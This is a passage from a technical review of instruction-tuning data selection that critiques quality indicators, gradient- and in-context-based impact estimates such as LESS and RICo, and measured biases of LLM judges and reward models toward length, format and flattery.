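A high correlation here need not mean that DAS can tell good mathematics data from bad. The mathematics candidates were three mathematics datasets and seven general ones, so a metric could do well just by recognising the subject. The medical candidates were one medical dataset and seven general ones. Suppose that scores and results are unrelated among the seven, but that the medical dataset lies $h$ standard deviations above their average on both. Over $n$ datasets in all, the correlation is

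$$r=\frac{h^2}{n+h^2}$$

With $n=8$ and $h=5$, this gives 0.76, although the metric has done nothing but pick out the medical dataset.

DAS did worse in finance and law. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to having only one candidate dataset from each domain, but medicine also had only one, and DAS did well there. They also argue, more convincingly, that general-purpose embeddings may miss the professional conventions that the finance and law benchmarks test.

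The older metrics did well only in some domains. QuRating, a set of text-quality raters, includes a score for how much expertise a text requires. This score predicted results well in mathematics and science but poorly for general text. Superfiltering was the best metric in finance and almost useless in mathematics and science. Some correlations changed sign between settings, so a developer who followed the metric would have chosen worse data in some settings.

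Correlations also changed sign between base models within one domain. In law, the three correlations for Deita's quality score had magnitudes of 0.46, 0.59 and 0.24, but their average had a magnitude of only 0.04, so they cannot all have had the same sign. The same is true of DAS in finance, where the magnitudes were 0.18, 0.57 and 0.14 and that of the average was 0.18.

Chance could explain many of these reversals. To be significant at the 5% level, a Pearson correlation has to be larger than about 0.71 with eight datasets, or about 0.53 with 14. The study has 324 combinations of metric, domain and model, so about 16 would pass this test even if no metric had any predictive value. A correlation of 0.46 from eight datasets is therefore compatible with a true correlation that is zero or negative.

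### Different models, different rankings

If an indicator measures something about the data alone, the best datasets for one model should also be the best for another. *OpenDataArena* compared the rankings of 23 datasets on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The Spearman correlation was 0.90 for mathematics but only 0.35 for science and 0.28 for code. For general tasks it was −0.32, and the dataset that came first on Qwen2.5 came 20th on Qwen3. With 23 datasets, only the mathematics figure is clearly different from zero.

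The team suggests that Qwen3 had already learned what the general datasets could teach it. If so, no score computed from the text alone could predict the datasets' value for both models. Harada and colleagues also found that a dataset's benefits depended on the model. Some models improved with almost every dataset, while others hardly improved with any.

In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of reasoning data that predict its value for models of different sizes. They translated 22,571 mathematics, programming and science problems into Polish and had a language model rewrite the reasoning traces in three ways. One version was a summary, one used childlike language with vague filler instead of details, and one was much longer. The questions and final answers stayed the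 same, so differences in subject or answer correctness can't explain the results.

They tuned two Polish models on each version, PLLuM (8 billion parameters) and Bielik (11 billion). The table shows accuracy in percent. The averages cover six tests. LightR1 is a set of hard reasoning problems in English. The redundancy ratio is the share of a text's length that a compression program can remove.

| Reasoning traces | Mean tokens (PLLuM) | Redundancy ratio | PLLuM average | Bielik average | Bielik on LightR1 |
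|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | – | 49.4 | 78.1 | 52.1 |
| Summarised | 399 | 0.441 | 46.3 | 69.9 | 26.4 |
| Standard | 2,613 | 0.623 | 51.3 | 79.2 | 53.7 |
| Childlike | 3,729 | 0.622 | 40.5 | 67.8 | 26.6 |
| Prolonged | 9,930 | 0.629 | 34.9 | 77.1 | 59.9 |

The standard traces gave the best average for both models. The prolonged traces badly damaged the smaller model but improved the larger one's hard reasoning. For PLLuM, the best predictor was the similarity between the question and the reasoning, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.75. For Bielik, the redundancy ratio had a correlation of 1.0 with results on LightR1. Langner and colleagues conclude that small models need reasoning that stays close to the question, while larger ones benefit from long and repetitive derivations.

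Each of these correlations is based on only four datasets. Four items can be ranked in 24 orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so the chance of getting one by luck is one in twelve. That is about 8%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the orders were random, about nine of the 108 correlations in the main set of results would be perfect, and six were. The perfect correlation for redundancy also depends on small differences. Three of the four versions have ratios between 0.622 and 0.629, and the two lowest scores on LightR1 are 0.2 points apart.

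Another problem with the conclusion about size is that the two models come from different families and were trained with different settings. PLLuM's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, was almost six times as high as Bielik's. That alone could have erased more of PLLuM's earlier training. Langner and colleagues also limited training examples to 8,192 tokens, although the prolonged examples averaged over 10,000. If the training program cut off the excess, many lost their final answers. This could explain PLLuM's poor results, although Bielik had the same limit and still improved on hard problems.

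### What varies along with the indicator

The Shanghai comparison covered many more datasets than the Polish study but, unlike that study, did not hold the questions fixed and had little control over how the datasets differed. Long reasoning traces usually come from recent reasoning models, so a dataset with long responses is also likely to be newer and to have answers written by a stronger model (the teacher). It may also have better questions.

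Release date is clearly related to the results. With Qwen2.5 as the base model, the average mathematics score rose from about 35 for datasets released in 2023 to about 56 for those from the third quarter of 2025. If responses grew longer over the same period, length and performance would correlate even if length had no effect. The correlation that remains between length $x$ and performance $y$ after allowing for date $z$ is

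$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If date had a correlation of 0.85 with both length and performance, controlling for date would shrink the reported correlation of 0.81 to 0.32. Both 0.85 values are invented, but the example shows how much a trend over time could account for.

Training settings varied too, although the team describes its comparison as one in which only the data changes. For datasets with long reasoning, it raised Qwen2.5's learning rate tenfold and the maximum length of an example from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. These choices are sensible, since a limit of 4,096 tokens would cut most long traces short, but some of the apparent benefit of length could come from the higher learning rate. The datasets also ranged from under a thousand examples to over a million, so the amount of training varied widely. The tests of response ratio and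 of long reasoning traces used equal token budgets to prevent this variation.

The datasets are also not independent of each other. The team traced the origins of 70 leading datasets and found that they repeatedly reused the same sources. GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, contributed to 13 other datasets in the mathematics graph alone. If several datasets share good source material and all have long answers, they count as several pieces of evidence for length as a quality indicator, even though they are closer to one.

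The team found the Omni-MATH benchmark in one training dataset and LiveCodeBench problems in another, and it used both benchmarks in its evaluation. A model trained on such data can do well on the matching test by remembering answers, regardless of the data's indicator scores.

### From whole datasets to single examples

Even a correlation free of these problems would not justify using the indicator to rank examples within a dataset. Let $x$ be an example's indicator score and $v$ its value for training, and suppose for simplicity that each example has a fixed value. Over a pool that combines several datasets $D$, the covariance of $x$ and $v$, which measures how far they rise together, has two parts:

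$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,v)=\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid D],\,\mathbb{E}[v\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(x,v\mid D)\big]$$

The first part compares the averages of whole datasets, and the second compares examples within the same dataset. Correlations across datasets are evidence only about the first part. The two parts can have opposite signs, as in this invented pool of four examples.

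| Dataset | Response length | Training value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 |
| A | 200 | 1 |
| B | 1,000 | 8 |
| B | 2,000 | 6 |

Dataset B has longer responses and a higher average value, so length correlates positively with value across datasets, even though the shorter response is better within each dataset. A developer who keeps the two longest responses in the whole pool gets both examples from B and does well, but one who has only B and keeps its longest response gets the worse example.

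OpenThoughts3 may be an example of this. Its responses are very long, and it supports the Shanghai team's advice to encourage long, explicit derivations. But Guha and colleagues, who built the dataset, had found that training on the longest answers to each question gave slightly worse results in mathematics and code than training on the shortest. Length may therefore be a reason to choose OpenThoughts3 over a dataset of brief solutions, but not to keep only its longest answers.

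## Estimates of training impact from gradients and in-context tests

To choose examples from a single dataset by their training impact, a developer needs an estimate for each example. The most direct definition compares a model trained on the whole pool $D$ with one trained on the pool without the example $z$. If $L_A(\theta)$ is a model's average loss on an assessment set $A$, the impact of $z$ is

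$$I(z)=L_A(\theta_{D\setminus\{z\}})-L_A(\theta_D)$$

which is positive if the model does worse without the example.

Nobody can afford to compute this for a whole pool, because every example needs its own training run. Alpaca would need 52,002 runs, which would cost about $810,000 at the $15.60 per run that Diddee and Ippolito gave for tuning on Alpaca. The results would also be very noisy, because the variation between repeated training runs is likely to be larger than the effect of one example in 52,002.

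Leave-one-out impact also understates the value of duplicated examples. If a pool contains a useful example twice, removing either copy changes almost nothing, so both get an impact near zero.

### Estimating impact from one gradient step

Gradients give a much cheaper estimate. The gradient of a loss, written $\nabla\ell$, is a list with one number per model parameter, each giving how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. In the simplest form of training, one step on example $z$ moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient:

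$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on an assessment example $z'$ changes almost linearly:

$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})\approx\ell(z';\theta_t)+\big\langle\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t),\;\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Substituting the training step gives

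$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})-\ell(z';\theta_t)\approx-\eta\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t),\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\big\rangle$$

For example, a model might have two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01, and a gradient of (1, 3) on the assessment example. A training example with gradient (2, 1) then gives a dot product of 2 + 3 = 5, so training on it lowers the assessment loss by about 0.05. A training example with gradient (2, −1) gives 2 − 3 = −1, so training on it raises the loss by about 0.01.

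This formula estimates the effect of training on an example at one point in training, not the effect of leaving it out of a whole run. It also has the opposite problem with duplicate examples, since each copy gets the full score.

### LESS, step by step

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) turned this formula into a selection rule in *LESS*. (They are a different team from the Xia and colleagues who tested LESS on OpenHermes and WildChat.) Selecting data this way is circular, because the gradients depend on the model's state during training, which depends on the data selected, which depends on the gradients. LESS avoids this with a short practice run on a random 5% of the pool, saving the model after each of four passes. The practice run uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

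LESS then computes a gradient for every example in the pool at each of the four saved points. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using earlier gradients, so LESS replaces each gradient with the step Adam would take, $\Gamma$. Even with LoRA, each step is a list of 135 million numbers for Llama-2-7B. LESS compresses each list to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the inner products between lists.

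Length causes another problem. The gradient of a response is an average over its tokens, and Xia and colleagues found that it tends to be smaller for longer responses. The plain product therefore strongly favoured short examples, and selecting by it made the models worse. LESS uses cosine similarity instead, which ignores the size of the gradients:

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

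Here $\theta_i$ is the model after pass $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that pass. If the target task has several parts, such as questions in nine languages, LESS averages the gradients of the assessment examples within each part. A training example's final score is its highest score on any part. The developer keeps the top 5% of training examples.

For a pool of about 270,000 examples, computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 graphics card. The developer can store the gradients and reuse them for other target tasks, so choosing data for a new task takes less than a minute. The method needs the practice run: when Xia and colleagues computed gradients with the untuned Llama-2-7B, the selected data gave an average score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 with the practice run.

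The table shows their main results on MMLU, TyDiQA (questions about passages in various languages) and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks).

| Model | Benchmark | Before tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
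| Llama-2-13B | TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B | TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine rows, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the full pool in five. But on MMLU, the two stronger models scored highest with no tuning, which a comparison of selection rules can't show unless it includes the untuned model.

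Gradients can reveal similarities between examples that are not apparent from their wording. For a Bengali question with a passage containing the answer, two rules that compared words or internal representations selected other Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS, which compares gradients, selected an English example that also required answering from a passage.

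Xia and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the gradient over tokens works less well for long responses.

### Which parts of the method matter

LESS represents examples by their gradients and chooses among them by their best score on any part of the task, so a good result could come from either the representation or the selection method. To separate the two, Nayak and colleagues combined gradients, RDS+ (which uses the model's internal activations) and ordinary text embeddings with five selection algorithms. They tested the combinations on five target tasks, mostly with Llama 2 7B and a pool of about 198,000 examples from Tülu 2.

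In one experiment, they sorted the pool into ten bands by distance from the assessment examples and trained a model on 500 examples from each band. When they measured distance with gradients, loss on the assessment examples rose steadily with distance. With the other two representations, loss barely followed distance, and sometimes the farthest band gave the lowest loss. This is strong evidence that gradients measure something about training that similarity of meaning does not capture.

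But lower loss did not reliably lead to better test scores. In the nearest band, text embeddings beat gradients on four of the five tasks despite much higher loss. Nayak and colleagues write in their conference summary that closeness measured by gradients consistently goes with better results, but their full experiments support this more firmly for loss than for test scores.

The selection algorithm mattered too. The original LESS algorithm, which keeps the candidates with the highest similarity to any one target, did consistently worse than the alternatives. It may pick thousands of examples that suit a few of the assessment examples and neglect the rest. A round-robin, which goes through the assessment examples in turn and picks the closest remaining candidate for each, worked best for small budgets. For larger budgets, the best algorithms used optimal transport to match the selection to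 the assessment set as a whole.

These advantages mostly shrank as the budget grew from 500 to 10,000 examples, and random subsets often matched or beat many selection methods. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on the advantage over random selection, under certain assumptions. The bound includes a term that shrinks in proportion to $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the budget and $d$ the number of dimensions. But with $d=8192$, going from 500 examples to 10,000 reduces this term by only 0.04%. The theorem can therefore explain the shrinkage they observed only if the gradients vary in far fewer dimensions, which Nayak and colleagues consider possible.

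The rankings also changed with the data pool. When Nayak and colleagues used Dolci Instruct, a newer collection, activations and embeddings matched or beat gradients on reasoning, coding and school mathematics, while gradients stayed ahead on TyDiQA. No selection algorithm was consistently best. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the untuned Qwen3 4B scored higher than versions tuned on selections from Tülu 2.

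Using a small model can greatly reduce the computation needed for gradient selection. Selecting data for Llama 2 7B with gradients from two 135-million-parameter models matched or beat random selection on all five tasks. But a third small model, Pythia-160M, gave results no better than random on several of them, so a developer would have to test the small model first.

### Putting the example in the prompt

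In-context estimates use no gradients and leave the model's parameters unchanged. The developer places a candidate example in the model's prompt, follows it with an assessment question, and measures whether the reference answer becomes easier to predict. The method relies on a theory that an example in the prompt affects a model somewhat as a small training step would. Yang and colleagues, who use this approach in RICo, concede that it does not reproduce the dynamics of real training.

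Nuggets, a rule from 2023, was the first to use this idea for choosing instruction data, according to *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* It compares how well the model predicts each answer with and without the candidate in the prompt, and counts the improvements. If $s$ measures how well the model predicts an answer, the score of candidate $z$ over $n$ assessment examples is

$$G(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s(y_i\mid z,x_i)>s(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

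where the bracket counts 1 if the candidate helps and 0 if it doesn't. A candidate that helps slightly on 60 of 100 questions and does serious harm on the other 40 scores 0.6, and one that helps greatly on 50 and leaves the rest unchanged scores 0.5. Nuggets also needs a great many predictions, since it typically tests every candidate on about 1,000 assessment examples.

RICo keeps the size of each improvement and adds a control for length. Yang and colleagues observed that a longer prompt tends to lower perplexity even when the added text is uninformative, so long candidates look helpful whatever they contain. They therefore compare each candidate $T$ with meaningless random text of the same length, $T^{\text{rand}}$. For assessment example $S_i$, the score is

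$$r_i(T)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(S_i\mid T^{\text{rand}})-\mathrm{PPL}(S_i\mid T)}{\mathrm{PPL}(S_i)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The candidate's overall score is the plain average of $r_i$ over the assessment set.

Suppose an assessment answer has a perplexity of 10 on its own. A short candidate lowers this to 8, and random text of the same length lowers it to 9.5, so the candidate scores (9.5 − 8)/10 = 0.15. A long candidate lowers the perplexity to 7, but random text of that length lowers it to 7.8, so the long candidate scores 0.08. Without the random-text control, the scores would have been 0.20 and 0.30, and the long candidate would have ranked higher.

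Random text is an imperfect control because it differs from a real example in more than its content. If meaningless text worsens the model's performance, any fluent passage will look helpful by comparison. An unrelated real example of the same length would be a stricter control.

In RICo, Yang and colleagues compute this score for only a sample of the pool. They label the highest-scoring part of the sample as useful and train a classifier on 4,500 of the labelled examples to predict the label. The classifier then selects from the whole pool. For most of Alpaca, selection therefore depends on impact predicted from the text, much as Deita's scorers predict quality from the text.

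Even scoring the sample takes a lot of computation. Testing 4,500 candidates on 1,020 assessment examples needs about 4.6 million predictions, not counting any with random text. Three training passes over all of Alpaca take about as much computation as reading 468,000 examples, so scoring probably takes at least ten times as much computation as training on the full dataset. Yang and colleagues report that training on their 15% selection took about a fifth of the computation of full training, but that figure evidently leaves out the scoring.

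### How much RICo gains from its choice of data

The method is called RICo in the preprint and RICO in the AAAI 2026 version. Both versions give the same scores, but the method's lead over the best earlier method falls from 2.06 points in the preprint to 1.48 in the conference version, because Yang and colleagues add LESS to the comparison. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B tuned on 15% of Alpaca. The averages cover two instruction-following benchmarks, four knowledge benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks. The category scores for the full dataset are calculated from the printed results.

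| Selection rule | Average | Instruction following | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RICo | 43.37 | 25.52 | 46.71 | 47.09 |
| LESS | 41.89 | 23.56 | 45.55 | 45.56 |
| Lowest perplexity | 41.31 | 19.35 | 44.45 | 46.53 |
| Nuggets | 41.07 | 18.63 | 44.56 | 46.22 |
| Superfiltering | 41.02 | 20.25 | 44.76 | 45.45 |
| Deita | 40.65 | 15.20 | 45.46 | 45.92 |
| Random | 40.52 | 12.13 | 45.18 | 46.89 |
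| AlpaGasus | 40.42 | 16.39 | 45.14 | 45.29 |
| Full dataset | 37.95 | 17.17 | 41.15 | 42.74 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.80 | 3.28 | 41.72 | 44.69 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that RICo beat the full dataset by 5.42 points. Random selection supplies almost half of that:

$$\underbrace{43.37-37.95}_{5.42}=\underbrace{(40.52-37.95)}_{2.57\text{ from using less data}}+\underbrace{(43.37-40.52)}_{2.85\text{ from the choice}}$$

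Using less data and choosing it with RICo improved different abilities. Using less data made instruction following worse but raised knowledge and reasoning by about four points each, perhaps because a shorter training run did less damage to what the pretrained model already knew. Choosing the data with RICo then added 13.4 points in instruction following, 1.5 in knowledge and 0.2 in reasoning. Nearly four fifths of the 2.85-point gain therefore comes from the two instruction-following benchmarks. One of these is AlpacaEval, for which GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and judged the models' answers against them. GPT-4 also wrote part of RICo's assessment set.

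The choice of budget also favoured RICo. Yang and colleagues picked 15% because RICo's average peaked there, then compared the other rules at the same size. At 5% and 10%, RICo averaged about 42.1, only 0.2 points above LESS at 15%. When GPT-4 compared the RICo and LESS models' answers on five sets of instructions, the two were almost level, with a winning score of 1.0019.

Still, methods that estimate impact had the two highest averages. The hand-made indicators ranged from 3.7 points below random selection to 0.8 above it. This supports the complaint that they capture training impact poorly, although the evidence comes from one pool, one model and the paper that proposed the winning method. For Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA2-7B, RICo was compared only with the full dataset. Its best selections scored 1.24 and 0.65 points higher, respectively, but a random subset might have gained as much.

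### Where impact and difficulty part ways

Rules such as IFD are based on the assumption that a model learns more from harder examples. If that were right, examples with high estimated impact should also be hard. Yang and colleagues compared the IFD scores of RICo's top 15% with those of all of Alpaca. The selected examples were harder on average, and the difference was statistically significant ($p=0.025$), but with samples this large, that result corresponds to a difference of only about 0.03 standard deviations. RICo also avoided the most difficult examples and kept some of moderate difficulty.

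*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* makes a closer comparison with a measure called in-context influence. For each candidate, the researchers find related examples, or probes, and measure how much the candidate reduces a probe's IFD when it appears in the prompt:

$$\mathrm{ICI}_{a\to b}=\mathrm{IFD}(y_b\mid x_b)-\mathrm{IFD}(y_b\mid a,x_b)$$

Here $a$ is the candidate and $b$ the probe. To select data, they average over the probes, giving more weight to those that differ more in meaning from the candidate, so helping with a near-copy counts for little.

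The abstract says that difficulty correlates negatively with influence, but the paper reports positive rank correlations between IFD and unweighted influence, 0.39 on Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 on WizardLM. The relation nearly disappears at the top of the rankings, where selection takes place. The hardest 10% and the most influential 10% shared 10.1% of their examples on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4% on WizardLM, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

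The two measures pick almost entirely different data, yet the models trained on that data were about equally good. The researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 10% of each pool, and GPT-4.1-mini compared these models' answers with those of models tuned on the full pool. The scores are winning scores, where 1 means level with the full-pool model.

| Pool and model | IFD | Influence, with diversity rule | Influence, without diversity rule |
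|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.198 | 1.215 | 1.155 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Mistral-7B | 1.248 | 1.261 | 1.198 |
| WizardLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.186 | 1.169 | 1.154 |
| WizardLM, Mistral-7B | 1.294 | 1.308 | 1.239 |

The full method, which skips candidates too similar to those already selected, narrowly beat IFD in three of the four rows. Without this diversity rule, selecting by influence scored below IFD in all four, so the full method's advantage seems to come more from the rule than from measuring influence.

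This weakens the complaint that indicators fail because they don't measure impact. A developer could use an indicator that ranks examples quite differently from an impact estimate and get an equally good model, because a pool may contain many subsets that work. However, a language model judged both methods, and the comparison didn't include a random subset of either pool.

The researchers did include random selection in a test on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, using 30% of the pool. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.0 when tuned on their selection, 29.5 on a random selection, and 44.2 on the full pool. The 16.5-point gap between their selection and the random one is far larger than in the general tests, and the random model fell so far below the full-pool one that something may have gone wrong in that run.

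### People still choose the target

Yang and colleagues say that RICo reduces human inductive bias. It removes the need to assume that long, difficult or well-formatted examples are better, but people still choose the assessment set, the weight of each example in it and the loss that measures success.

The weights given to different types of request can change how candidates rank. Suppose candidate A improves the prediction of essays by 0.10 and worsens that of short factual answers by 0.02, while candidate B improves essays by 0.02 and short answers by 0.05. With equal weights, A scores 0.040 and B scores 0.035. If short answers make up 60% of the assessment set, A scores 0.028 and B scores 0.038. RICo's ranking therefore depends on the mix of requests its source datasets happen to contain, even though it gives all 1,020 instructions equal weight.

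The loss also introduces preferences. A candidate example scores higher if it makes the exact wording of the reference answer more likely, but not if it only makes an equally good answer in other words more likely. If an OpenAI model wrote the reference, examples in a similar style have an advantage. The method's mathematics can also unintentionally favour some kinds of text. LESS uses cosine similarity to stop short examples from dominating, but Nayak and colleagues found that it still selected shorter examples than the other representations on all five tasks.

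Even in-context influence relies on hand-made indicators. It measures each candidate's effect as a change in IFD and picks the probes with Deita's complexity scorer, which was trained on ChatGPT's complexity judgments.

A selection rule can also aim at a judge's preferences deliberately. In *ProDS*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that open-ended questions have no single best answer, so selection should follow what people prefer. They have two models answer each assessment instruction and use GPT-4 to score the answers. They then compute the gradient that would make a model favour the better-scoring answer, and select training examples whose gradients point the same way. On Llama-2-7B, this beat LESS by 0.6 points on MMLU and 0.4 on TyDiQA, too little to distinguish from chance. *ProDS* does show that an estimate of training impact can contain a judge's taste as fully as a quality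 rating does, because someone has to choose what the impact is measured on.

Defenders of impact estimates can reply that these choices are at least visible and serve a stated goal. The developer of a hand-made indicator has to be right about both which answers users want and which training data will produce them. With an impact estimate, the developer judges only which answers users want and relies on measurement for the rest, and other people can inspect that judgement. Nayak and colleagues' assessment set for school mathematics has eight examples, which anyone can read in a few minutes and replace if they disagree.

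A set that small may represent the task poorly, though. Nayak and colleagues express the risk in a bound on the trained model's loss on the real task $T$, when a developer selects the subset $S$ using the assessment set $Q$:

$$L_T(\theta_S)\;\le\;W_1(S,Q)+W_1(Q,T)+L_S(\theta_S)+\text{other terms}$$

$W_1$ is a distance between two collections of examples, and $L_S(\theta_S)$ is the loss on the selected data. Better selection can reduce the first term but not the second, which is the gap between the assessment set and what users ask. The proof makes assumptions about the loss that language models don't satisfy, so the bound can serve as a guide but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

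The reply is therefore strongest when the goal is narrow. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about passages in Bengali can collect examples of exactly that, so the gap will be small, but it can be large for a general assistant. In the Tülu 3 test by Ivison and colleagues, selecting data to match a set of difficult user requests gave a worse average than selecting at random. Choosing requests to represent everyone's needs takes the same kind of judgement as deciding what good data looks like, and is just as easy to get wrong.

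## What the scorers themselves prefer

The preferences in a quality rating come from the scorer, whereas those in an impact estimate come from the assessment set. Researchers can measure a scorer's preferences without training a model on the data it selects. They change one feature of an answer, such as its length or layout, keep the content the same, and check whether the score or verdict changes.

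A preference that shows up in such a test may be one the developer wants. Most users like clear and complete answers, and a scorer should favour them. The preference becomes an error when it leads the scorer to pick a wrong answer, ignore its instructions or reward text that adds nothing. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) counts a preference for specific details, such as numbers, as a bias, while Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, count a preference for vague claims as one. Both papers are concerned with cases where the scorer gives the feature more weight than the quality of the answer, so they don't contradict each other.

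### Length, format and tone in LLM judges

Recent measurements of length preference disagree, largely because they use different methods. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on pairs of MT-Bench answers and found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Norman and colleagues found correlations of 0.0025 or less for the same three models.

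Soumik's design is the better test of a preference for length, because MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length. A correlation near zero could hide a preference for length if the longer answers were often worse. If they were often better, even a fair judge should show a positive correlation, and it is odd that none of the 21 judges showed a substantial one.

Soumik also used 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, as they should. Only some judges made the error in the expanded pairs. On those pairs, GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, which could be chance with 50 pairs.

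Format had a larger effect than length. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. On the same scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but it suggests that people may prefer markdown slightly, and much less than most of these judges do.

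In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five current ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each question came with a better and a worse answer. In separate tests, GPT-4-Turbo padded one answer with redundant sentences, rewrote it in an emotional tone or added an invented citation. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the altered answer.

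| Change | Altered answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Better | +9 | −4 | −19 to −10 |
| Padding | Worse | +13 | +2 | −4 to −1 |
| Invented citation | Better | +6 | −14 | −39 to −32 |
| Invented citation | Worse | +12 | −13 | −36 to −14 |
| Emotional tone | Better | −16 | −61 | −77 to −55 |
| Emotional tone | Worse | +5 | 0 | −4 to −1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that rated Alpaca for AlpaGasus, favoured padded answers, while the 2026 judges prefer answers without padding. Adding padding or a tone to the worse answers changed how often the newer judges chose them only slightly, but this means little because they had chosen those answers only 2% to 6% of the time before the additions.

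GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for padded answers is plainly an error. The newer judges' preference for unpadded ones is harder to classify. Padding adds no information and probably makes an answer less clear, so many users would agree with them. But the prompt told the judges to ignore length, and a developer can't rely on them to follow that instruction. Lukassen and colleagues concede that the judges may also be right to distrust a made-up citation. The tone test has a similar problem. One angry answer to a sum includes "Do I have to spell it out for you?", which a developer is unlikely to want in the training data even if the total is correct.

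In all of these tests, a judge chooses between two answers, whereas data selection usually rates examples one at a time. Lukassen and colleagues did not test single ratings, but they also audited eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. For tone, citations, answer order and claims about what most people prefer, the median model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. These shifts would affect a developer who ranks examples by score, even though no verdict changed.

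People also prefer longer responses, so a fair audit measures a judge's preference for length against theirs. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three LLM judges chose the response that flattered the user about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

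### Judges and their own writing

A judge may give its own answers high scores because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares those scores with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

Other studies compare each judge with the rest. *UDA* (2025) reports that judges' ratings of their own answers on Arena Hard ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings to 90% above them. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated every other model more strictly than the average judge did on one benchmark, but rated its own answers 0.412 above the average. An average of judges is a weaker standard than a gold judgment because the judges may share a bias.

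Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know whose work they were rating. With labels, judges gave higher scores to anything marked as their own and lower scores to anything marked as another's, whatever its real source. Developers rarely tell a judge who wrote a training example, so labels should matter little in data selection. But the judges in this experiment rated selections rather than free text, so they had no writing style to recognise, whereas a judge that rates training examples does see the style.

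### Reward models and the comparisons behind them

A reward model might only reproduce the preferences of the people whose comparisons trained it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this on four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. For each of five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a language model rewrote 100 answers to strengthen that feature, and three people voted on each pair.

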